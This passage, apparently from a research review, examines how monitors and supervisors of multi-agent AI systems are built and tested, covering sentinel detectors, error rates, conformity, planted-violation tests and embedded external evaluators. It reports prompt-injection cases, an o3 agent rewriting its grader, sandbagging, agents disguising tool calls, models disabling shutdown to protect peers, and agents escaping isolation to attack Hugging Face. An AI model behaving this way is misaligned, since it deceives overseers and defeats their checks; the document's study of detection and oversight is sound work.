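The study mainly tests coverage. With a detection radius of 10 units, an enforcer covers about 2 per cent of the map at any moment, and Tamang and Bora blame this limited range for many of the failures. The enforcers follow hand-written rules and read no conversation, so shared context could not have biased them. Correcting a healthy drone would presumably do no harm in this simulation, whereas stopping a healthy agent in a real system can do harm.

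### Sentinels on the message channel

The sentinel that He and colleagues built represents a multi-agent system as a graph, with agents and tools as nodes and messages and tool calls as edges. Before the system starts, a language model uses the system's configuration to identify normal paths through the graph and possible attacks, and security experts revise the result. During a run, the sentinel adds each event to the graph. It checks permissions with rules, uses language models to judge the content of messages, and compares the path so far with the known attacks. If the path looks suspicious but no single step does, the sentinel checks the steps again with a stricter threshold, and a person decides if it still finds nothing.

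In one case study, an email assistant has separate agents for sorting, summarising and answering mail. A message disguised as a notice from the personnel department asks the assistant to forward a malicious link. The sorting agent gives the message low priority, and the answering agent forwards the link. Ordinary replies take the same path through the graph, so the sentinel has to detect the attack from the text and the recipient's address.

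The other case uses Magentic-One, a Microsoft system with an orchestrator and a shared ledger. A text file contains an instruction to run it as a program, supposedly the only way to make its contents readable. The orchestrator passes this instruction on, and another agent runs the code, which uploads a local file to an outside server. As printed in the appendix, the text file also seems to contain a forged exchange in which the user agrees to this. A sentinel could mistake such text for real consent unless it knows who sent each message.

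He and colleagues report that the sentinel detected these attacks, but give no miss rate or false-alarm rate. Their software copies events into a queue without making the agents wait, so an action could take effect before the analysis finishes unless the system holds the action at a decision point.

*Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gosmar and Dahl, 2026) provides the missing error rates for a similar design, which the pair first proposed in September 2025. A sentinel can run beside a single agent, act as a gateway for all messages, or listen to the whole channel without intercepting anything. It reports problems to a coordinator agent, which sets the rules and decides whether to quarantine an agent or withdraw its access.

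They tested a listening sentinel on 500 attacks and 500 harmless messages, all written by a language model. Many of the harmless messages contained suspicious phrases, for example because they quoted attacks.

| Detector | Missed attacks (of 500) | False alarms (of 500) |
|---|---|---|
| Four text-matching rules | 370 | 50 |
| Gemma 4 12B, a small language model | 81 | 57 |
| Gemma 4 12B with the rules | 81 | 84 |
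| Qwen3 8B, another small model | 283 | 11 |
| Qwen3 8B with the rules and a check of senders' behaviour | 224 | 58 |

The rules caught no attacks that Gemma had missed, and they added 27 false alarms. They did help Qwen, which scored many attacks just below the risk threshold. When Gosmar and Dahl chose a lower threshold on half of the data and applied it to the other half, Qwen's detection rate rose from 40 to 69 per cent and its false-alarm rate from 1.6 to 4.1 per cent. A sentinel that misses many attacks may therefore need a lower threshold rather than a different model.

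Gemma caught all 100 attempts to leak data but only 68 of 100 fabrications, such as false statements presented as fact. This is a concern for agents that share notes, because a false note saying "restart approved" is also a fabrication. Gemma had to judge the fabrications without looking anything up, and a sentinel could not know from general knowledge whether an engineer gave approval in incident 18.

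Gemma took about 9.5 seconds per message on a laptop, while the rules took well under a millisecond. At that speed, Gemma can monitor a fast conversation but can't approve each message before delivery. The main reason to monitor the whole channel is to detect patterns across several agents, such as collusion, but Gosmar and Dahl did not test this. Almost all of their messages stood alone. In a separate test of 100 longer conversations, the check of senders' behaviour caught 40 of 50 attacks but also flagged all 25 conversations in which somebody had a good reason to repeat a question.

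### A manager built on the same model

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a supervisor that worked for several months alongside the agent it supervised. An agent called Claudius ran small shops in the company's offices, and Anthropic gave it a manager agent, Seymour Cash, which set targets and approved or denied financial requests. Both agents used the same model and discussed the business in a shared channel.

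After the manager arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80 per cent and Claudius gave away half as many items. But the manager approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop the full price of the item. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, until an employee told them that US law forbids such contracts. Anthropic attributes the agents' common blind spots to their shared model and concludes that the manager was not much help and may have been a hindrance.

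A fixed procedure seems to have worked better than the manager. Anthropic considers one of its most effective changes to be requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before making an offer. But the company changed many things during the experiment, including the model, so the sales figures don't isolate the effect of the manager or the procedure.

The manager's authority was also easy to undermine. While the staff were choosing a name for the manager, an employee persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for one suggestion. Claudius then confused naming the manager with electing one, and announced that a human employee had become chief executive. The people running the experiment had to give control to Seymour Cash, their original choice. Journalists testing the shop in their newsroom also staged a successful "boardroom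 coup" against it, according to To Vima. A supervisor whose authority depends on what other agents believe can lose it through a false message.

### When agents correct one another

A supervisor that can overrule other agents may fix their errors, but it may also replace right answers with wrong ones. Sakib and Das (2026) measured both effects in *Preventing Error Propagation in Multi-Agent AI through Runtime Monitoring*. Two small models, Phi-3 and Gemma 2, answered multiple-choice questions separately. Each then read the other's reasoning and answered again, and a third model, Llama 3.2, chose a final answer after reading everything. The table gives the number of errors that each step fixed and the number it introduced.

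| Subject | Phi-3 after reading Gemma 2 | Gemma 2 after reading Phi-3 | Llama 3.2's choice, compared with Gemma 2's first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 20 fixed, 1 introduced | 5 fixed, 2 introduced | 6 fixed, 2 introduced |
| Machine learning | 6 fixed, 2 introduced | 4 fixed, 2 introduced | 5 fixed, 2 introduced |
| Networking | 11 fixed, 3 introduced | 5 fixed, 6 introduced | 7 fixed, 9 introduced |

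In cybersecurity, the exchange raised Phi-3's accuracy from 60 to 93 per cent, above Gemma 2's 88 per cent alone, so Phi-3 did more than copy Gemma 2. In networking, the exchange slightly lowered Gemma 2's accuracy, and the judge, despite having the most information, was less accurate than Gemma 2 alone.

*The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026) gives a formula that explains how this can happen. Let ε be the share of answers that are wrong at first, r the share of wrong answers that a revision fixes, and c the share of right answers that it spoils. The error rate afterwards is

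ε′ = ε + (1 − ε)c − εr

Revision improves accuracy only if εr > (1 − ε)c, or equivalently ε > c/(c + r), where ε is the initial error rate, r is the fraction of wrong answers that are corrected and c is the fraction of right answers that are spoiled. On the networking questions, Gemma 2 initially got 9 of 98 wrong, an error rate of 9.2 per cent. The exchange fixed 5 of those 9 but spoiled 6 of the 89 right answers, so r is 0.56, c is 0.07 and the threshold is about 10.8 per cent. Because Gemma 2's initial error rate was below the threshold, the exchange increased its wrong answers from 9 to 10, even though it was about eight times as likely to correct a given wrong answer as to spoil a given right one. A supervisor therefore has to be more careful about overruling agents that are already more accurate.

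The differences in networking amount to one or two questions, so they are weak evidence about these particular models. Despite the paper's title, the experiment had no separate monitor to decide when to intervene. Sakib and Das define a distance between two agents' reasoning as a possible warning sign, but they don't report its miss rate or false-alarm rate.

### Deference to the group

A supervisor that reads the other agents' conclusions may adopt them. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes how a group can become certain of something none of its members was sure about at first. One agent makes a doubtful claim, others repeat it, and each repetition makes the next agent more likely to agree. In the incident-response system, the diagnosing agent might write that a restart is probably approved, the repairing agent might drop the word "probably",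 and the reporting agent might tell customers that an approved repair is under way. A supervisor could count three confirmations, although all three come from one guess. The risk is greater if no agent is assigned to criticise or check claims.

Experiments show that models sometimes defer to a group. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) tested twelve models on nine tasks. The six that were most reliable alone conformed to the group in 10.4 per cent of cases, compared with 32 per cent for people in Solomon Asch's 1951 experiment. But each model tended to conform most on the tasks it found hardest, so a supervisor would defer most often where its own judgement is weakest. If the agents also make most of their mistakes on those tasks, the supervisor will be most likely to miss violations where they are most common.

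*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) found that peers who agreed on an answer were more effective at misleading a model that had been right than at correcting one that had been wrong. Models were also more likely to choose an answer labeled as coming from an authority, whether or not it was correct. The paper recommends that agents check their peers' answers rather than count them as votes.

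Most of these experiments used artificial groups. *CONCAT* (2026) criticises earlier work for showing models either a unanimous group or scripted opposition, whereas deployed agents give a mix of right and wrong answers with varying confidence. A supervisor clearly instructed to look for faults might also defer less than a model that is only answering a question.

### Violations that nobody reports

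An agent can recognise a violation, refuse to join in and still not tell anyone outside the group. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained groups of up to nine agents that shared one model, one message board and one reward for their joint result. During training, the share of runs in which agents reviewed one another's work rose from 40 to 67 per cent. The agents also still almost always refused harmful actions. At every stage, at least 99 per cent of the agents acting as engineers refused to sign a falsified safety report.

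However, reports to humans declined persistently in two of the three test scenarios, one about a takeover and the other about a cyberattack. In the third, about whistleblowing, reporting fell in the middle of training and then recovered. Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, but their experiments don't isolate the cause. More peer review within a group therefore doesn't guarantee that an outside overseer will learn of a violation.

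A model may act to protect another model without being told to. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that every model it evaluated, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, did so, for example by introducing deliberate errors or disabling a shutdown process. Yang, in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, also lists inflated scores among the outcomes, which matters most for a supervisor that grades other agents. The cause is unclear, but according to Fortune (2026), the researchers suggested that models may imitate human behaviour in their training data or have a general aversion to harming other agents. These results come from constructed scenarios, so they show that a supervisor could protect another agent but not how often it would.

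### Inside the system or outside it

The best argument for an embedded supervisor is that it can act before an error spreads. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and found that faults tended to enter early, often before the step that human reviewers had marked as decisive. In most runs, the record contained evidence that could have stopped the failure, but no agent used it. A supervisor that reads messages as they arrive could use such evidence while the damage is still small. It would also know what the agents are trying to do, which helps it recognise when a command that looks diagnostic is really a repair.

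Agents detected an error in about a third of these runs but never removed its effects, so detection alone did not help. The sample contains only failures, which leaves out any runs that agents rescued, so the figures don't show how often detection works in general. But they do show that a supervisor needs a way to undo an error's effects as well as detect the error. In the incident-response system, for example, cancelling the restart would still leave "restart approved" in the notes for another agent to find.

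An added reviewer can correct many errors when the faults are in messages. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* tested both an inspector agent that reviewed and corrected messages and a mechanism that let agents challenge one another's outputs. At best, they recovered 96.4 per cent of the errors made by faulty agents. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) proposes a safeguard in the message layer that works without retraining the agents, but acknowledges that checking messages during a run slows the system down.

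A separate supervisor is slower to learn what the agents are doing, but it can get its facts from other sources. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also supports this, since the controls it found most relevant include reading evidence that the working agent ignored and checking beliefs against the environment. For the restart, that means checking the approval log. An embedded supervisor could also do this if it had access, but a separate supervisor never has to read the notes, so nobody can use them to persuade it.

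Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, would go further and divide power among the agents, as constitutions divide it among branches of government. Some agents make the rules, others do the work, and others judge the results before anything irreversible happens. Ruan objects that in ordinary agent systems a single agent can plan an action, take it and evaluate it. Under this proposal, the orchestrator could still assign the restart, but it could not decide what counts as approval or judge whether the repairing agent had it.

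The proposal is a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, and it comes from the NetX Foundation, which develops the blockchain system the paper recommends. Its example, a cross-border financial settlement, is a design, not an experiment. Separate roles would prevent an orchestrator from approving its own decision, but the judging agent could still run on the same model as the others, read the same false note and make the same mistake despite its formal independence.

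### Who checks the supervisor?

He et al. assume that their sentinel has not been compromised, but they admit that the language model inside it can hallucinate, contradict itself or be misled by manipulated input. A second supervisor could watch the first, but it would need supervision too. If it read only the first supervisor's summary, it would also tend to miss the same violations.

The chain can end with a component that people can inspect fully, such as the approval checker, or with a person who has separate evidence. Gosmar and Dahl's division between sentinel and coordinator is only a partial answer. If the coordinator has only the sentinel's report, it will act against the wrong agent whenever the report is wrong. The category in the report may be wrong even when the alarm is justified. Gemma put only 8 of the 50 identity attacks in the right category and labeled most of the others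 prompt injection. A coordinator that relied on the category might therefore quarantine an agent when it should have revoked a stolen password.

False alarms matter more when a supervisor has more power. Suppose Gemma's error rates hold in a system where one message in a hundred is an attack. Among 10,000 messages, it would catch about 84 of the 100 attacks and raise about 1,130 false alarms, so roughly 93 per cent of its alarms would be false. Ordinary traffic would probably produce fewer false alarms, because Gosmar and Dahl deliberately made their harmless messages difficult. But if every alarm led to quarantine, the supervisor could soon remove most of the healthy agents even with a much lower false-alarm rate.

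A bad supervisor can do worse than chance. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested a simple monitor that could stop a single agent's work. In one comparison, the monitor stopped the agent on 186 tasks. The agent got 100 of these wrong in a control run without the monitor, but stopping it on 186 tasks at random would have caught about 130 wrong answers. One of the monitor's checks looked for numbers that no tool had returned, and list numbering or parts of dates sometimes triggered it.

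A mistaken supervisor can also change what the other agents believe. The results on authority labels suggest that if it announces that a restart has approval, the others will tend to accept a claim they might have questioned from a peer. A designer can limit the damage by letting the supervisor hold an action but not approve one, and by making a quarantine expire unless a person confirms it. The supervisor could still delay an urgent repair by mistake, but it could not authorise a forbidden one or shut an agent out permanently.

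## How can a monitor's independence be tested?

A diagram of a system shows what a monitor shares with the agents it checks, but finding out how many violations the monitor misses as a result requires a test. Live systems rarely provide such a test, because nobody knows for certain which actions were violations. *Monitoring AI Systems In Production* (Gauci, 2026) summarises a report by NIST, the US standards institute, which found no validated methods for monitoring AI systems in use and found that reliable data on the right answers was often missing. A tester therefore has to create cases with known answers.

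### Planted violations

For the approval rule, the tester could set up a copy of the incident-response system, write "restart approved" in the shared notes, leave the approval log empty and add a restart request to the record. The request violates the rule regardless of how the agents or the monitor interpret it. In *All Monitoring Papers*, Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models work covertly against their developers, likewise recommends tasks where a developer can be certain whether the failure is present, for example because the agent has a hidden side task.

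The tester also needs permitted requests that resemble the violations, such as restarts with a genuine approval for the right incident. Otherwise a monitor could get a perfect score by blocking every restart.

Several versions of the monitor then judge the same requests. Each version in the table differs from the one above it in one respect, so the tester can tell what caused a change in the miss rate.

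| Version of the monitor | What has changed |
|---|---|
| The agent's own model, asked inside the agent's conversation | – |
| The same model, with the whole conversation pasted into a new session | The action no longer appears as the monitor's own |
| A different model, with the same text | The model |
| The different model, without the agent's explanations | The agent's account |
| The different model, without the explanations but with the approval log | The evidence |

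Suppose that the tester plants 200 violations. The monitor misses 20 of them both inside the agent's conversation and in a new session, 24 only inside the conversation, and 6 only in the new session. If the setting made no difference, the 30 violations missed in only one setting would split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 24 to 6 would occur by chance about once in 700 tests. The tester should still compare false alarms, because the monitor may be stricter about everything in the new session. Language models also don't always give the same answer twice, so the tester should repeat the comparison several times.

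### Violations by the agent itself

A planted request is off-policy, meaning the agent didn't generate it, so a test that uses one can miss a model's leniency towards its own work. The tester therefore repeats the comparison with violations that the agent commits. For example, the agent could handle 300 incidents with misleading notes and decide whether to restart the database. The tester still uses the approval log to identify which restarts were violations. When the agent requests a restart, the tester can copy the record at that moment and give it to every version of the monitor, so they all judge the same action.

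The tester then counts the joint failures, the tasks in which the agent broke the rule and the monitor missed it. The tester can also plant one violation in each of the 300 tasks to find out whether the agent and monitor tend to fail on the same ones. Suppose the agent broke the rule in 60 tasks and the monitor missed 30 of the 300 planted violations. If the two failed independently, about 6 of the 30 misses would fall in the 60 tasks where the agent broke the rule. If 15 do, the covariance between their failures is positive, and the monitor's average miss rate of 10 per cent understates the danger.

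### What 300 trials can prove

Suppose the tester runs 300 tasks and finds no joint failures. If joint failures occur with probability p per task and the trials are independent of one another, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The upper 95 per cent bound is the value of p for which this chance is 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The test therefore does not rule out a joint failure rate of up to about 1 per cent, which would mean 1,000 undetected violations in 100,000 tasks. For n trials without a joint failure, the upper bound is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 trials. A single joint failure in 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6 per cent.

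This is a bound on undetected violations per task, not on the monitor's miss rate. If the agent broke the rule in only 30 of the 300 tasks and the monitor caught all 30, its miss rate could be as high as 9.5 per cent. If the agent never broke the rule, the test doesn't show how well the monitor detects violations.

The trials also have to differ enough to count separately. Thirty small variations on each of ten incidents may provide little more evidence than ten trials, and ten trials without a failure give an upper bound of about 26 per cent on the failure rate.

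### Why false alarms decide whether a monitor is usable

Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions, of which 100 are violations. Its monitor catches 98 per cent of the violations and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the permitted actions. It raises 98 true alarms and 0.05 × 99,900 = 4,995 false ones, so fewer than 2 per cent of its alarms are true. If a person needs ten minutes to check each alarm, the company must pay for about 850 hours of work to find 98 violations.

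If v is the share of actions that are violations, s the share of violations that the monitor catches and f its false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are genuine = vs / (vs + (1 − v)f)

Catching every violation would add only two true alarms. To make half of the alarms genuine, the company would have to reduce the false-alarm rate from 5 to about 0.1 per cent. A tester can't confirm such a low rate with a few hundred permitted actions, because a monitor with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate could still raise no false alarms in 300 of them.

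People get worse at checking alarms when most are false. Srikumar and Nguyen point to cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, 71 per cent of staff in security operations centres experience burnout, and important signals routinely go unnoticed. Offline monitoring at AI companies also depends on people. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes monitors that flag suspicious transcripts and human reviewers who judge whether the activity is concerning and decide what to do. A test should therefore include the reviewers, because a tired reviewer may dismiss a violation that the monitor flagged.

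A second, slower check can reduce the load. If it dismisses 95 per cent of the false alarms and 10 per cent of the true ones, about 250 false and 88 true alarms remain, so roughly a quarter are true. However, the miss rate rises from 2 per cent to about 12.

### How well do AI models audit agents?

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested language models as auditors of stored agent logs. The logs came from MALT, METR's collection of records of frontier models working on test tasks. Human reviewers had labelled part of the collection for misconduct. The auditors were GPT-5, GPT-5 nano, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to classify the logs. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have prevented the refusals, but they stayed close to METR's prompt to keep the results comparable.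 In a running system, a refusal would count as a miss unless the system blocked any action that had not received a verdict.

At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the strongest auditors caught nearly all reward hacking, in which an agent cheats on a task to get a better score, and around 80 per cent of sandbagging. In one log, OpenAI's o3 discovered that it shared a code library with the program grading its work. It changed the scoring function so that every submission would pass, and explained this in its reasoning. All the auditors recognised the cheating, but the explanation made it easy to detect. The sandbagging logs are somewhat artificial, since researchers typically told a model to sabotage the task and then edited those instructions out of its reasoning.

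Hall and Thompson found that false alarms rose as they tried to catch more of the misconduct. They conclude that the models they tested are unsuitable where an auditor has to catch nearly every case, but extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is. An estimate is easier because an investigator can correct for known error rates. If a is the share of actions that the auditor flags, then

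v = (a − f) / (s − f)

In the company with 100,000 actions, the monitor flags 5.093 per cent of them, and the formula gives the correct share of violations, 0.1 per cent. But when violations are rare, the result is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate, f. If the real rate were 4.9 per cent, the same number of alarms would imply that 0.2 per cent of actions were violations. An investigator would therefore need to measure the false-alarm rate very precisely, on the same kind of work.

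The study compares auditors but doesn't test their independence. Hall and Thompson have only begun to examine whether a model judges other models from its own company more leniently.

### The Hugging Face investigation

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs a July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, and OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages in a store of software packages, and about 700 joined the attack. The main purpose seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

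Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, often many millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million entries from the message store, which made up more than 70,000 messages and files. This was too much to read in the time available, so they delegated much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and used roughly $400,000 in computing credits.

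About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so it was itself under investigation. The rest ran on an internal OpenAI model. The analysts were therefore independent of the agents' conversations only in that they read them in separate sessions. METR found that the analysts often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading.

In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and gave the change a harmless-looking description. The analyst that wrote up the case didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analyst then made the account worse by suggesting that the first might have overstated the problem, because the agent had approval from the message board and, as far as it knew, perhaps from the project's owner. But the approval on the board came from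 other agents, so the second analyst made much the same mistake as the repairing agent in incident 18. One case can't show how often a second analyst repeats or adds to the first one's error.

The analysts also made simpler mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators took some time to notice these errors and expect that others remain. They didn't notice the analysts lying to them, but couldn't rule it out.

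METR checked what it could by hand:

- The investigators read excerpts behind the analysts' claims, though these were hard to interpret without a lot of context.
- They took a random sample of 100 messages and looked for the action that had written each one. From this, they concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the message board.
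- They compared their reconstructed times with exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions.
- They looked for tampering. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had disguised some of their tool calls so that the record showed a different command from the one that ran. All the cases that METR found were small and obvious experiments.

The sample of messages is a good check on whether evidence was missing, but not on whether the analysts interpreted it correctly. To test their interpretation, an investigator could plant transcripts with known violations among the real ones and count how many the analysts report. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues argue more generally in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that the tools evaluators use to inspect agents also need evaluation.

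METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors. It also says the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the available time without the analysts.

### When the test has to be repeated

Test results can become outdated even if nobody changes the monitor. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) explain how this could happen when AI developers use their own coding agents, in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, the Oxford and SaferAI analysis that described the delays in offline monitoring. One of their methods treats the organisation as connected activities, such as writing code, reviewing it and monitoring the agent. They use it to examine what happens when several activities vary within their acceptable range at the same time and no part of the system fails.

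When a company replaces an agent's model, the agent's behaviour changes abruptly, but the monitor is still calibrated to the old model. This mismatch could arise when a company starts using a model internally before it has finished testing the model or updating the monitors. The tester should therefore test the monitor on fresh output from the new model before the switch. Similarly, events such as a model update can trigger a new assessment under a specification from the European standards body ETSI, according to Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* (2026).

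Human reviewers can also lose their independence by reading the agent's explanation before its code. Carlucci and colleagues expect this even when reviewers have plenty of time. A company could measure the effect by planting faults in code, withholding the explanation from a random half of the reviewers, and comparing how many faults each half finds.

The slowest change is that the agent's blind spots enter the tests and documentation that reviewers use to judge its work. The agent also reads this material for its next task, which reinforces those blind spots. People should therefore store the planted violations where the agent cannot read or change them, and write at least some of them without its help.

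Carlucci and colleagues also describe a shared cause of failure that comparing models would not reveal. The same policies govern the developer, the agent, the reviewers and the monitor. Under pressure to work faster, a company may allow more exceptions, delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything and leave its review requirements unchanged as the amount of code grows. Each decision may be reasonable, but together they weaken all the checks at once.

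Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to suggest some of these patterns and haven't confirmed that any of them occurs in practice. The method also assumes that people and systems are doing their best, so it doesn't cover an agent that deliberately evades its monitor.

According to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, OpenAI has tested its monitoring systems against recorded and simulated incidents in which advanced agents tried to evade or disable them. However, a model may recognise a simulation. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that a test environment that looked realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. In an OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about being evaluated respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, contrary to what one might expect. Models that did better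 in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even where the absolute rates were inaccurate. A monitor that recognises a planted violation could also be more alert than usual, which is a reason to base planted violations on real records.

### Who should run the test?

A developer that tests its own monitor chooses the cases, the threshold and the results to publish. IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for checking whether systems and software meet their requirements, distinguishes three kinds of independence from the developer. Technical independence means that the testers form their own understanding of the system and did not build it. Managerial independence means that a separate organisation decides what to examine and how, and can report its findings without the developer's permission. Financial independence means that the developer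 doesn't control the testers' budget.

METR's investigation had each of these only in part. The investigators formed their own view of the attack, but they used OpenAI's data and model. OpenAI set the period under investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. METR took no payment but accepted free computing credits. It acknowledges that it depends on good relations with AI companies, and that its wish not to discourage them from inviting investigators affected some drafting decisions. METR still stands by its conclusions, and reports that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions except where noted.

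Apollo Research wants to make outside scrutiny more regular through embedded evaluators, independent researchers who work inside an AI company. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model can't establish, for example, whether the company's monitors cover everywhere it uses the model. Under Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a developer makes specific safety claims, and the evaluators try to verify or falsify them and publish the result.

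In November 2026, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, applied this to monitors. Marius Hobbhahn is Apollo's chief executive. Their six proposed claims include these three:

- Monitors cover every setting in which the company uses agents internally.
- If a rogue internal deployment occurred, the monitors would detect it.
- The monitors themselves can be trusted.

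An evaluator could check coverage by comparing the agent sessions in the company's computing records with those that reached the monitor, and could test detection by planting violations. Whether the monitor can be trusted is harder to test, especially since developers often build monitors from their own internal models. METR faced the same difficulty when it couldn't exclude deception by GPT-5.6 Sol. The proposal covers only whether the company would notice and disclose misbehaviour, not whether it could block or contain an agent.

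Apollo also has a commercial interest in monitoring. Apollo Research's *From Research to Product* presents Watcher, its own tool for monitoring coding agents. If Apollo finds that a developer's monitors are weak, the finding may help sell Watcher. Building a monitor has probably made Apollo a better tester, but someone without a competing product should repeat its most important tests.

### Cost, access and confidentiality

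METR's narrow investigation of one incident used about $400,000 worth of credits. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that a full investigation, including the causes in the model's training, could take weeks or months. Few organisations have the necessary skills, and nobody has agreed on what those skills are. Cadena 3's *Evaluadores de IA embebidos* reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, called for much more standardised qualifications for evaluators. It also reports that Anthropic was criticised for choosing the consulting firm Accenture as its first evaluator. Tests with planted violations should cost far less than an investigation, because the tester knows in advance what to look for.

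OpenAI's first embedded evaluations show how a developer can limit evaluators' access. On 16 November 2026 the company signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is to place six people inside OpenAI for four months. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access is limited to agreed claims, models and periods, and that OpenAI selects the employees it may speak to. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. She argues that employees help outsiders discover what they have overlooked. Evaluators who depend on the developer to tell them where to look may overlook the same problems it does, much like a monitor that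 reads only the agent's summary.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangement, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi considers the four organisations good choices but concludes that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

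Confidentiality can also weaken a published result. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

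Developers have good reasons for some secrecy, since a list of the places a monitor doesn't cover would help an attacker. Carlucci and colleagues suggest that companies publish aggregate or redacted figures and give the full data to a designated auditor in confidence. The figures could include monitoring coverage, the delay between an alarm and a response, and the number and age of exceptions to the rules. The public would then have to trust the auditor about the details, so a close relationship between auditor and developer would do more damage than if anyone could check the data.
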